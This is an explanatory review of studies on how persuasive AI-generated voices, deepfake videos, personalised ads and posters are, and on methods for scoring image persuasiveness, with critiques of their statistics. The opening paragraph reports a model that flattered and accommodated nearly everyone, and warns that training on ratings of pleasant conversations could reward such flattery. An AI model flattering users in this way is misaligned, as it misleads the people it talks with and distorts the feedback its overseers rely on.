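The model flattered and accommodated nearly everyone. This behaviour was related to how people experienced the conversation but not to how far their opinions moved. If this holds generally, software that learns from ratings of how pleasant conversations are could reward flattery that doesn't persuade. The experiment had no typed version, so it can't isolate the effect of speech. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice and text agents as sparse.

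Other experiments vary only the voice. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but some had a male-sounding voice and others a female-sounding one. The two groups were equally persuasive overall, but agents with female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. Agents with male-sounding voices showed no such drop. A scorer that uses only the transcript would miss this pattern, and so would one that gives each voice a fixed bonus or penalty.

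An AI-generated speaker's accent can also affect persuasion in ways researchers don't expect. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most of them then watched an AI-generated woman with either a British or an Indian accent accuse a politician of being the driver. The researchers predicted that the Indian accent would be less convincing because of known prejudice against foreign accents, but people who heard it gave higher ratings of the politician's guilt on average. The difference was small, with accent explaining about 1% of the variation in ratings. British listeners may be better at noticing something artificial in a familiar accent, though the researchers have only tentative evidence for this.

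Knowing that a voice is artificial seems to affect opinions of the speaker more than opinions of the message. Alber, Askay and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, showed 500 adults the same video, in which an AI voice told a story about addiction to flavoured vapes. Afterwards, some were told that the narrator was AI and others that it was human. Those told it was AI rated the speaker 3.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 among those told it was human. Their average ratings of the message's perceived effectiveness were 3.51 and 3.75, and the differences in this rating among all the study's groups were not statistically significant.

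The study does not show that a health department can disclose an AI voice without making its message less persuasive. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the loss in perceived effectiveness between about zero and half a point (95% confidence interval). The study also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about tobacco.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally persuasive"

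The same problem affects a more prominent claim about deepfakes. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing assistance initiative. Each participant then watched one video, either real or a deepfake, that argued for or against the initiative, and answered again. According to TechBuzz News (2026), the Utah Valley University team had filmed two researchers reciting the same script and used AI to replace one person's face and voice with the other's. This isolates the effect of the fakery well, because the script and the medium stay the same.

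Amacher and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in opinion change between deepfakes and real videos, and concluded that deepfakes influenced voters "just as effectively as real media". The result is too imprecise to support this. If half of the participants saw a deepfake, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.16 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the real videos shifted opinions by 0.2 standard deviations and the deepfakes appeared to do the same, the true effect of the deepfakes could be anywhere from 0.04 (almost nothing) to 0.36 (nearly twice the effect of the real videos).

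An equivalence test could support the claim. It requires choosing in advance the smallest difference that would matter, for example 0.05 standard deviations, and then checking whether the whole confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. With 632 people, the interval would be too wide to meet that threshold. The report gives neither a confidence interval nor an equivalence test.

Amacher and colleagues measured opinion change as the absolute difference between each person's two answers, which ignores its direction. Someone who became more opposed after a video supporting the initiative counts the same as someone who became more supportive. People who happen to answer slightly differently the second time also add to the total, so even a video with no effect would appear to change opinions. Without a group that saw no video, there is no way to tell how much of the change was noise.

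The study has stronger evidence on detection. Only 16.4% of people who saw a deepfake recognized it as one, while 58.7% thought it was real. These results show that the deepfakes were believable, but not whether they were persuasive.

### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A video can influence people who don't believe it is genuine. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) mainly uses a video of a fictional official who seems to admit taking a bribe. The second of its three experiments randomly assigned 275 people to different versions of the video, with different warnings. In the control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). The table omits the groups that saw the real video with a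 warning.

| Video | Warning beforehand | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | None | −0.29 |
| Real | None | 2.18 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 |
| Deepfake | "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 |
| Deepfake | "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control version. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, or 37% as much. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 50 people.

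The general warning had no detectable effect on whether people thought the video was fake, but it reduced the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings by more than half. A scorer that predicted only how authentic a video looks would have missed this change.

Even people who accepted that the video was fake were influenced by it. Among the 47 who received a warning and said that the video was a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 0.43, compared with −0.29 in the control group. This comparison is weaker than the others because these people were not a random group and may have differed from the rest in other ways. The official was also fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some participants may have judged the official guilty in the way that filmgoers judge a character guilty while knowing that the film is fiction.

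Larger experiments had similar results. Spearing and colleagues ran two, with 1,250 people each, and in both a specific warning reduced the effect of the accusation without eliminating it. In the second, some participants also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even with both the warning and the voiceover, the video still had about half the effect it had when the witness seemed respectable and there was no warning. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar pattern in two countries, where viewers found deepfakes of politicians far less believable than genuine videos but still thought less of the politicians.

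These results don't show that video was responsible, because no group in the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky or by Spearing and colleagues read the accusation as text. The control groups received no accusation. A written confession with the same warning might have influenced people just as much, since written misinformation also tends to keep influencing people after it is corrected.

### Clicks and shares

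Advertising trials can measure what people do on their phones. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers: Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements*, randomly assigned 21,328 customers of an Indian retailer to receive one of three adverts on WhatsApp. One was an AI-generated video in which an avatar of the brand's ambassador greeted the customer by name and recommended something based on their past purchases. The others were a personalised image with text and a video that was the same for everyone.

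The personalised AI video's click-through rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalised image's and 6.5 points higher than the generic video's, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025). The generic video's rate was therefore about 3 points higher than the personalised image's, so video may have attracted clicks even without personalisation.

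The trial can't show whether AI made the adverts more persuasive. Unlike the image, the AI video had movement, speech and a familiar face, and it differed from the generic video in wording and personalisation. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would have needed personalised videos recorded by a person. They estimate that 100,000 of those would cost $12 million, compared with $220,000 for the AI versions. AI's practical benefit here may just be making personalised video affordable. Customers also saw only one advert, and some may have clicked because it was strange to hear an avatar say their name.

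A click is a behaviour, and is weak evidence of a change in attitude. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured attitudes and actions, such as signing a petition, after conversations with AI. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. In a second study, telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. If videos work similarly, a scorer trained on clicks could predict them accurately but fail to predict changes in attitude.

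Pooled results also depend on the outcome measured. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. The meta-analysis found that AI was less effective than human communicators at changing what people intended to do. Overall, the two did not differ in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, but in one-way formats such as newscasts, AI had a larger effect on behaviour.

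*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) showed 973 people AI-generated and human-made videos on matched topics in health, the environment and entertainment. It measured detection of AI video and willingness to share, but not viewers' opinions of the topics, so it doesn't show whether the videos persuaded them. Similar matched pairs would be useful for comparing the persuasiveness of AI and human video.

### Which comparisons isolate the medium

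| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues: video or transcript | Medium | Spoken words and key visual information |
| WashU: fake video, audio or headline | Medium | The kind of false claim |
| Amacher and colleagues: real or deepfake video | Source of the face and voice | Medium and script |
| *The Sound of Persuasion*: male or female voice | Sound of the voice | The AI's instructions |
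| Spearing and colleagues: British or Indian accent | Accent | Script and speaker's appearance |
| OpenAI: AI or human speech | Speaker, and probably wording | Clip or conversation |
| Kapoor and Kumar: AI video or image | Movement, speech and presenter | Personalisation |
| Kapoor and Kumar: AI video or generic video | Personalisation and wording, possibly production method | Medium |

Only the comparisons by Wittenberg and colleagues and by Barari, Lucas and Munger isolate the effect of the medium, and most of the messages they tested were political. Their results are averages over many items or viewers, which may be a poor guide to any particular video. In a study of climate videos, *More than scientists*, characteristics of the speaker explained over 21% of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt to act, while a set of text features that included length and sentence complexity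 explained only 3%. Older, attractive men filmed in nature were the most motivating. Something else about the videos might explain these associations, but they suggest that a scorer using only the transcript would miss a lot.

Differences in production quality can also confound comparisons between videos. PsyPost's *TikTok edits can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests* reports that two popular edited videos of Donald Trump raised his favourability by 3.1 and 2.2 points, while similar edits of Joe Biden had no significant effect. The Trump videos were also better made, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the politician from the effect of the editing. An experiment that compares an old video generator with a new one would face the same problem.

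There is less evidence on still images made by AI. The WhatsApp trial used images only as a comparison for video, and it had no group without an advert, so it can't show whether the images persuaded anyone. The cigarette-pack trials tested pictures against text, but the pictures were photographs of diseased bodies that smokers saw every day for weeks. A health department with an AI-generated poster could use those trials as a rough guide, but it would need its own experiment to learn whether the poster works.

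## How can the persuasiveness of an image be scored?

A health department with fifty AI-generated anti-smoking posters can score them in two main ways without recruiting smokers. It can use a scorer trained on people's ratings of other images, or have a language model rate each poster on qualities that usually help an advert persuade. Both approaches are recent, and earlier work mostly sorted images by their purpose.

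### Politicians, memes and adverts

In 2014, Joo and colleagues used a dataset of politicians' photographs with labels for gestures, emotions and whether the politician looks trustworthy or dominant, according to *PVP*'s survey of earlier datasets. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, describe the aim as inferring communicative intent. But intent is different from effect, since a newspaper can print a flattering photograph of a candidate without winning the candidate any votes.

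The dataset also ranks the photographs by persuasiveness, but the approach depends on faces and gestures, which a photograph of a blackened lung, for example, doesn't have. In *ImageArg*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) object that such work doesn't extend to other kinds of image.

Later datasets covered more kinds of image but mainly recorded which persuasion techniques the images used. One from 2017 labels adverts with their topic, their intent and strategies such as humour or symbolism. Another, from 2021, labels memes about vaccines, politics and similar subjects with techniques such as smears, name-calling and loaded language. Software trained on labels like these can detect that a poster appeals to fear.

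The department can know which technique a poster uses without knowing how persuasive the poster is. A photograph of a gangrenous foot and a clumsy drawing of a skull both appeal to fear, so even a detector that made no errors would give them the same label. Counting techniques doesn't solve this, because a poster that uses three at once may just be cluttered. The department could weight each technique by its average effect, but then all its fear posters would get the same score.

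### ImageArg: what a picture adds to a tweet

Liu and colleagues measured force more directly, by asking how much an image adds to a written argument. Annotators read the text of a tweet and rated how convincing it was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (compelling). They then saw the same text with its image and rated it again. The image's score is the average over three annotators of

max(rating with image − rating without image, 0).

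The researchers counted an image as persuasive if its score was above 0.5. They started with 286,000 tweets about gun control, immigration and abortion, and discarded over 99% because the text didn't clearly make an argument. The first version of the dataset has 1,003 tweets, all for or against gun control. Of their images, 259 counted as persuasive and went on to the next round of labelling.

Subtracting the first rating is a good idea because it gives the image no credit for the strong argument printed above it. But the formula counts every fall in the rating as zero. Suppose two annotators raise their ratings by one point after seeing the image and a third lowers it by two. The average change is zero, yet the image scores 0.67 and counts as persuasive. Random changes in the ratings can therefore only raise the score, as in the deepfake study by Amacher and colleagues. The annotators also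 knew that an image had just appeared. A control group that rated the same text twice would show how much ratings rise without an image.

Annotators found it hard to agree on how the images persuaded. Liu and colleagues first asked them to choose between logos (an appeal to reason), pathos (emotion) and ethos (credibility). Agreement was only 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and uses the same scale. It rose to between 0.51 and 0.58 when annotators answered yes or no for each appeal separately. Some annotators saw sadness or anxiety in a picture that others thought had no emotional appeal. Any detector trained on such labels is learning from inconsistent judgments.

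Many images in political tweets are charts, slogans or screenshots of articles, so they persuade partly through their text. In *Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments*, Quadras, Stede and Wachsmuth criticize earlier studies for using images that either matched the argument loosely or consisted largely of text. They instead test images made specifically to support an argument.

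### PVP: ratings with a record of the viewer

*PVP* is closer to what the health department needs, because its images promote everyday behaviour and come with ratings. It contains 28,454 images for 596 messages, such as "Do not smoke". For each message, GPT-4o wrote three reasons under each of nine strategies. Eight of the strategies cover four kinds of consequence: how other people will see you, how you will feel, how others will feel, and anything else. Each kind has one strategy about the benefits of the behaviour and one about the harm of avoiding it. The ninth strategy appeals to the behaviour's popularity.

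The researchers then took one image per reason from the image generator DALL-E and one from Google, which gave 54 images per message. They discarded an average of about six per message because the images didn't convey their reasons or relied heavily on text.

A survey company recruited 2,521 people in Korea, balanced by gender and across age groups from the twenties to the fifties. Each person saw the images for one message and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each image motivated them to adopt the behaviour. Four people rated each image. The ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, since nobody checked whether the raters changed their behaviour. The raters also completed questionnaires about their personality, values and moral views, and said whether they already practised the behaviour. Those who did gave an average rating of 5.0, compared with 4.3 from those who didn't.

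*PVP* records both the strategy and the rating for each image, so it gives a rough idea of how much the strategy matters. Images showing how bad the viewer would feel averaged 5.83, while images showing how badly others would think of the viewer averaged 3.73, a large gap on this scale. But each strategy covers about 3,000 images, and a scorer that used only the strategy would give all of them the same score.

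#### The trained scorer

The researchers wanted software that could predict how a particular person would rate a particular image. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open language model that can't process images, so they used GPT-4o to write a description of each image. The small model received the description, the message and the viewer's answers about their values. The researchers trained it on 63,423 ratings to output a score from 0 to 10, and compared it with models that had no such training.

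| Scorer | Input | Rank correlation with individual viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on PVP | Description | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | Image | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Description | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Description | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Image | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | Description | 0.07 |

The best scorer used only descriptions of the images, so it has the same weakness as the caption-based tests in PersuasionBench. Its result doesn't show that descriptions work better than images, because the researchers trained only the model that reads descriptions, and GPT-4o did better with the image itself.

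The scorer's absolute numbers are of little use, so whatever it has learned is in how it orders the images. Its typical error was 3.4 points on an 11-point scale. If ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 10, always guessing the average would give a typical error of about 3.2 points. The real ratings cluster around 4.65, with extra peaks at 0 and 10, so always guessing 4.65 would probably work about as well as the scorer.

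People disagree about these images, so a rank correlation of 0.25 is less poor than it sounds. Lee and colleagues put agreement among the original raters at 0.151. If that is roughly the correlation between two people's ratings of the same images, even a scorer that predicted the average rating perfectly would correlate with a single viewer's ratings at no more than √0.151, or about 0.39.

Under the same assumption, the average rating from four people would correlate with a fifth person's rating at 0.151 × √4 / √(1 + 3 × 0.151), which is 0.25. So the trained scorer predicts a stranger's rating about as well as a panel of four would, and GPT-4o does about as well as a panel of two. This rough calculation suggests that the scorer is more useful than its correlation alone implies, although a panel of four is still a poor substitute for an experiment.

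The 0.25 is harder to interpret because average ratings differ between messages, from 1.70 for "Do squats" to 8.19 for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians". With 2,521 raters and 596 messages, only about four people saw each message, and the same people rated nearly all of its images, so the difference may come from the messages or from who happened to rate them. Either way, a scorer can gain some correlation by learning that road-safety images get high ratings and exercise images low ones. That wouldn't help the department, whose fifty posters all have the same message.

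The researchers also tested the scorer on images used in its training. They held back one rating of each image for the test and trained the scorer on other people's ratings of the same image. The scorer reportedly also performed well on messages left out of its training, and that result is a better guide to how well it would score new posters.

#### Extreme ratings and viewers' values

The correlation rose to 0.32 when the researchers tested the scorer only on images rated 0–2 or 8–10. They argue that telling good images from bad ones matters more in practice than ordering the mediocre ones, which is reasonable. But removing the middle of any scale tends to raise a correlation, because only the large differences are left. A department with new posters also doesn't know in advance which will get extreme ratings. Training on extreme ratings alone made the scorer worse (0.27), probably because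 it had fewer examples.

Psychological information about the viewer helped very little. The correlation was 0.23 without it, 0.25 with the viewer's values or moral views added, and 0.23 with personality traits added. The gain was larger for topics such as personal finance, where values plausibly matter, than for safety.

Even this small gain may come from recognizing individual viewers rather than from psychology. Each viewer rated dozens of images, and some of those ratings were in the training data. A profile with scores for ten values, such as "Benevolence: 6.0, Conformity: 3.5", nearly identifies one person. The scorer could have learned that this person rates harshly, rather than how benevolence affects ratings.

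The dataset's analysis also includes some very strong correlations with personality, such as 0.95 between agreeableness and ratings of images that show harmful consequences. Correlations that strong are very unlikely to hold at the level of individual people, given how little the traits improved the scorer.

#### Later scorers trained on PVP

Lee and colleagues simplified the task to a yes-or-no question of whether an image is persuasive. They used only the AI-generated images and converted each rating into a vote, depending on whether it was high or low for that rater. They kept an image only if at least three-quarters of its votes agreed, which left about 1,030 of 14,161 images.

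They then trained four small vision-language models on about 820 of these and tested them on the rest, which had different messages from the training set. Balanced accuracy was between 72% and 76%, compared with 51% to 65% when they only prompted the same models. Also training some of the models on explanations written by larger models hardly changed the accuracy.

These results are encouraging, because the models looked at the images themselves and the messages were new. But they apply only to the 7% of images on which people agreed fairly clearly. For most of the others there may be no right answer to predict, because people disagree. If the department's fifty posters are all competent, people will probably disagree about many of them too.

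### Why general image metrics miss the message

A department without a trained scorer might use the metrics that developers use to evaluate image generators. One of the best known, CLIPScore, uses a model called CLIP to convert the image and the prompt into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the two lists are. This works reasonably well for a prompt that describes what the picture should contain, such as "a red bicycle against a brick wall".

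Adverts differ from other images because the prompt is often a message. Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2024), in *CAP*, give the example "I should drink Gatorade because it would help me win". A picture of a bottle and two cans matches "Gatorade" but doesn't show the reason. A picture of an athlete running with the bottle does, although the prompt mentions no athlete. Public service adverts are even harder because they usually have no product to show. Two posters could both convey "stop smoking for your family" with no objects in common.

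Aghazadeh and Kovashka showed people two AI-generated images for the same message, asked which conveyed it better, and checked whether various metrics agreed with the answers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha from the first version of their paper, which they posted in December 2024. They revised the paper in October 2025.

| Metric | What it measures | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Predicted human preference for the image | 0.11 |
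| CLIPScore | Similarity of image and prompt | 0.17 |
| VQAScore | Probability that a model says the image shows the prompt | 0.31 |
| CAP alignment | Similarity of the inferred and intended messages | 0.71 |
| A second person | | 0.88 |

CLIPScore scored both kinds of image in these comparisons the same on average, although people preferred one kind 92% of the time. ImageReward scored real commercial adverts well below generated ones. Aghazadeh and Kovashka consider this an error because the messages came from people's interpretations of the real adverts, which should therefore convey them.

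FID measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. In one test, it ranked FLUX, a newer and better image generator, below the older SDXL. A metric of this kind can penalise an original advert because it may look nothing like existing ones.

The people who ran these comparisons were also promoting a rival metric. But CLIPScore failed for a clear reason, and nothing in its design suggests it would do better in someone else's test.

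### The CAP scores step by step

CAP stands for creativity, alignment and persuasiveness. It relies on a language model's judgement, guided by ideas from marketing research, rather than on ratings like those in PVP.

Suppose the department wants a poster for the message "I should give up cigarettes because I want to see my daughter grow up" and has two candidates. Poster A shows a cigarette in a red circle with a line through it. Poster B shows a girl at her graduation beside an empty chair with a lighter on it. The numbers below are invented.

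First, a vision-language model describes what each poster shows. The later steps use only this description, as the PVP scorer does.

Next, a language model infers the message from the description. Without training for this task, the model often gets the message wrong. For a Subaru advert about being able to stop safely, it inferred a message about driving with confidence. Aghazadeh and Kovashka therefore trained the model on 250 real adverts, each paired with correct messages and wrong ones that mentioned the same objects, so that it had to learn the meaning rather than match words. Without this training, the model's agreement with people was only 0.18.

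For Poster A, the model might infer "I should give up cigarettes because they are bad for me", and for Poster B, "I should quit smoking because I could miss my child's future".

The third step compares the inferred message with the intended one. Software measures the similarity of the two actions and of the two reasons separately, and combines them:

alignment = (action similarity + 4 × reason similarity) / 5

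- **Poster A:** action 0.95, reason 0.30, so alignment is (0.95 + 1.20) / 5 = 0.43
- **Poster B:** action 0.85, reason 0.75, so alignment is (0.85 + 3.00) / 5 = 0.77

The reason counts four times as much as the action because almost any anti-smoking poster conveys the action. With equal weights, the posters' scores would be much closer, at 0.63 and 0.80. Aghazadeh and Kovashka compared several weights on a subset of images and found that agreement with people was 0.51 with equal weights and 0.68 with a weight of four. If those images were also in the final test, the choice of weight will have slightly inflated the result.

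For persuasiveness, a language model reads the description and gives the poster a mark from 0 to 5 on each of seven questions.

| Component | Question | Poster A | Poster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Does it address the intended audience? | 2 | 4 |
| Benefit | Does it show what the viewer gains? | 1 | 2 |
| Appeal | Does it use the intended appeal (reason, emotion or credibility)? | 2 | 5 |
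| Elaboration | How detailed is it? | 1 | 4 |
| Originality | How unusual is it? | 1 | 4 |
| Imagination | Does it help people imagine something new to them? | 1 | 4 |
| Synthesis | Does it connect things that are usually unrelated? | 2 | 3 |
| **Average divided by 5** | | **0.29** | **0.74** |

"Elaboration" here means visual detail, whereas in the elaboration likelihood model it means careful thinking by the audience. The full persuasiveness score also accounts for how well the poster conveys the intended reason.

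The creativity score divides alignment by the image's average similarity to the objects that the message names, plus 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. If Poster A has an alignment of 0.43 and a similarity of 0.25, it scores 0.43 / 0.26 = 1.65. If Poster B has an alignment of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.20, it scores 0.77 / 0.21 = 3.67. An image scores high if it conveys the message without simply depicting the objects it names. The score's agreement with people (0.55) was lower than for alignment, but people also agreed less with one another about creativity (0.73).

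The seven questions have a basis in marketing, but they don't ensure that the score measures persuasiveness. Four of them (elaboration, originality, imagination and synthesis) are about creativity or richness. A plain poster with a quitline number might lead more smokers to call but still score badly on all four. The language model's biases also affect the score. *The Face of Persuasion* (Aghazadeh and Kovashka, 2025) examines one possible bias by comparing model-judged persuasiveness for adverts that differ only in the gender or race of the people shown.

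### The human check of CAP

Aghazadeh and Kovashka checked the persuasiveness score against human judgments of 60 pairs of images, with two people judging each pair. The score's agreement with people's choices was 0.80, which was 0.53 higher than that of a language model that read the same description and answered one direct question about how persuasive the image was. Their *CAP* poster reports that including the intended reason raised agreement by 23% over the seven components alone.

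In the paper's first version, two people choosing the more persuasive image agreed with each other at 0.71. Software can score higher than this, because the limit for a perfect scorer is about √0.71, or 0.84, by the same calculation as for the PVP ratings. A score of 0.80 is therefore possible, but it is suspiciously close to that limit when the trained PVP scorer reached only 0.25 on the same subject. The 0.80 and 0.25 measure different things, though, and choosing between two images is easier than predicting one person's rating. The sample is also only 60 pairs, so the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

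#### Why the parts agree less than the whole

The software barely agreed with people on single components. For synthesis, agreement was −0.03 in the first version, slightly worse than chance. People also disagreed with each other, with agreement ranging from 0.34 on the type of appeal to 0.74 on detail and originality.

Aghazadeh and Kovashka explain that combining the components lets their errors cancel out. For example, if seven independent marks each pick the better image 65% of the time, a majority vote picks it 80% of the time. But each mark has to be better than chance, because a majority vote among seven random guesses is still random. Cancelling errors can't be the whole explanation if most components really are at chance level.

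A general impression could also explain it. If one image is obviously better, people will tend to choose it on most questions, and the language model will tend to give its description higher marks. The people and the model may disagree about which qualities make it better and still choose the same image overall. In that case the combined score measures overall quality, and the seven questions mostly measure the same thing repeatedly.

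The low figures for single components may also be partly an artefact of alpha and similar statistics, which can be low despite high agreement when one kind of image nearly always wins. If a person and the software each prefer the same kind of image in 92% of pairs, they would agree in about 85% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree in 88%, kappa, one of these statistics, is only (0.88 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.2.

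#### Did the pairs make the test easy?

In each pair, an image generator made one image directly from the message and the other from a detailed description of an advert, which a language model had written by expanding the message. The image made from the expanded prompt probably won nearly every time. People thought it conveyed the message better in 92% of comparisons. For public service messages, the plain prompts often produced images containing only text, so some pairs may have compared an image of a sentence with a complete scene.

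The score also favours expanded prompts by design. One language model adds detail and unusual elements to the prompt, and another then scores the image higher for having them. In the first version of the paper, images from expanded prompts scored higher than images from unexpanded prompts by the same generator on six of the seven components, for both commercial and public service adverts.

If people preferred the expanded-prompt image for persuasiveness as often as they did for alignment, a rule that always picked that image would match them in 55 of the 60 pairs. The rule's alpha would depend on how the researchers coded the choices. If they recorded "plain" or "expanded", it would be about zero, and CAP's 0.80 would be impressive. If they recorded "left" or "right" and varied the positions, it would be about 0.83, slightly higher than CAP's.

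A second test avoided this problem by comparing two real adverts on the same topic. Agreement between the software and people was at or below zero on five of the seven components. When Aghazadeh and Kovashka pooled all the components, agreement was 0.34. Agreement between two people, calculated on the same pooled components, was only 0.31, compared with 0.89 for the generated images.

The software therefore did about as well as a person on real adverts, but neither was reliable. These pairs may have been unusually hard, because the two adverts differed in message as well as picture. The department's task lies between the two tests, since its posters share a message but probably differ less obviously in quality than the generated pairs did. On this evidence, the department could use CAP to discard posters that fail to convey the intended reason, but it shouldn't rely on small differences in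 score to pick the best of the rest.

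## Do vision-language models judge images as people do?

The simplest way to score a poster is to show it to a vision-language model and ask whether it is persuasive. This requires no training ratings or list of criteria, and the model works from the poster itself instead of a description. But the models classify images as persuasive far too often. Park and Kim found this even with images that people agreed on, which should be the easiest to judge.

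The study used the PVP dataset and kept only images that all four raters scored 0–2 or all four scored 8–10. That left 384 unpersuasive images and 178 persuasive ones, for 184 messages. Half of the images came from DALL-E and half from the web. Each model saw an image with its message and answered yes or no.

### How often the models say yes

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, found 98.9% of the 178 persuasive images, but people agreed with only 51.0% of its "persuasive" verdicts. These percentages imply that it labeled 345 images persuasive, 176 correctly and 169 wrongly.

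| | People: persuasive | People: not persuasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: persuasive | 176 | 169 | 345 |
| GPT-5: not persuasive | 2 | 215 | 217 |
| Total | 178 | 384 | 562 |

GPT-5 was right about 391 of the 562 images (69.6%), while a program that always answered "not persuasive" would have been right about 68.3%. GPT-5 can still tell the two kinds apart to some extent. It was right about 98.9% of the persuasive images and 56.0% of the unpersuasive ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of about 77%, compared with 50% for the program. But it called 61% of the images persuasive, while people called only 32% persuasive.

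GPT-5's rejections are therefore more reliable than its approvals. When it rejected an image, people agreed 215 times out of 217, so a health department could use it to discard weak posters and lose very few good ones. About half the posters it approved, however, would be weak. That share depends on how many of the images are persuasive. If half of the test images had been persuasive, 69% of its approvals would have been correct at the same error rates.

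The other models made the same kind of error, and most made it more often. The balanced accuracies in the table can be calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 51.0% | 69.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.2% | 44.1% | 60.1% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.8% | 46.3% | 63.9% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 40.5% | 55.0% | 64% |
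| Qwen3-VL 8B, standard | 87.1% | 49.8% | 68.2% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning | 96.6% | 44.9% | 61.2% | 71% |

Larger models weren't reliably better. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did slightly better than the 27-billion-parameter version. The pattern also held when Park and Kim included images on which the raters agreed only slightly, for a total of 4,531 images. On this set, GPT-5 had a recall of 94.0%, a precision of 46.0% and a balanced accuracy of about 69%.

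A fair target for these models is below 100%, because new annotators who judged the original 562 images for Park and Kim matched the original labels only 77.8% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy was about eight points lower than that. The 77.8% figure doesn't show whether the new annotators called images persuasive more or less often than the original raters did. If they did so more often, part of the models' apparent leniency would really be strictness in the original raters.

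If the models gave graded scores, the department could easily correct for leniency alone by raising the pass mark, but it can't do this with yes-or-no answers. A higher pass mark also wouldn't help when a model scores a weak poster above a strong one. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) suggests that leniency and accuracy are largely separate. It compared 16 vision-language models that marked physical errors in videos, and the strict and lenient halves agreed with people about equally well on average. Among the strict models alone, the rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.42.

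### Which cues mislead the models

To find out what influenced the models' judgments, Park and Kim measured each image with other software. They call these measurements visual persuasive factors and group them by colour and brightness, composition, and content.

For colour, the software measured how intense and varied the colours were and whether the main one suited the message. GPT-5 named three suitable colours for each message, such as black, red and grey for a warning about kidney damage, and the main colour counted as suitable if it was one of them. For composition, a model predicted where people would look. The researchers calculated how much of the predicted attention fell near the centre, or near the four points where lines dividing the picture into thirds cross. For content, they recorded whether the image showed an object named in the message, a person, or readable text.

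Most of these factors differed between the images people found persuasive and the rest. The main colour suited the message in 53% of persuasive images and 38% of unpersuasive ones. Brightness made no difference by itself, but darker images were more persuasive when the message warned of harm.

The models' judgments differ from people's most clearly on the content factors. The table gives odds ratios, so a value of 2 means that the feature doubles the odds of a "persuasive" judgment.

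| The image shows | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object named in the message | 3.36 | 2.87 | 2.68 | 2.03 | 2.73 |
| A person | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 2.48 |
| Readable text | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.47 |

Park and Kim, who focus on the object named in the message, conclude that models mistake plausible cues for sufficient evidence. Among images that people found unpersuasive, showing that object roughly doubled the odds that GPT-5 would wrongly call the image persuasive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any judge that relies on a helpful but imperfect cue will make many of its mistakes where the cue is present. If the models relied on the object too much, their verdicts would be more closely associated with its presence than people's are, but the table shows a weaker association.

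The evidence that models and raters differ is stronger for images with people or text. All four models favoured images with a person in them more than the raters did. The raters tended to give images with text lower ratings, while GPT-5 was neutral about text and the other three models tended to favour it. One possible reason is that image generators often misspell words, which may lower people's ratings more than models' ratings. Only 124 of the images had text, so the estimates for text are rough.

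Combining the factors with a model's verdict predicted the human labels better than the verdict alone. Park and Kim measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen persuasive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unpersuasive one. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-5's verdicts reached 78.8%, and adding the factors raised this to 85.1%. The other three models gained between 8.9 and 10.9 points. The factors alone reached 71.8%, about the same as Gemma 3 or GPT-5-mini, although only a few of them, which match the image with the message, reflect what the image means.

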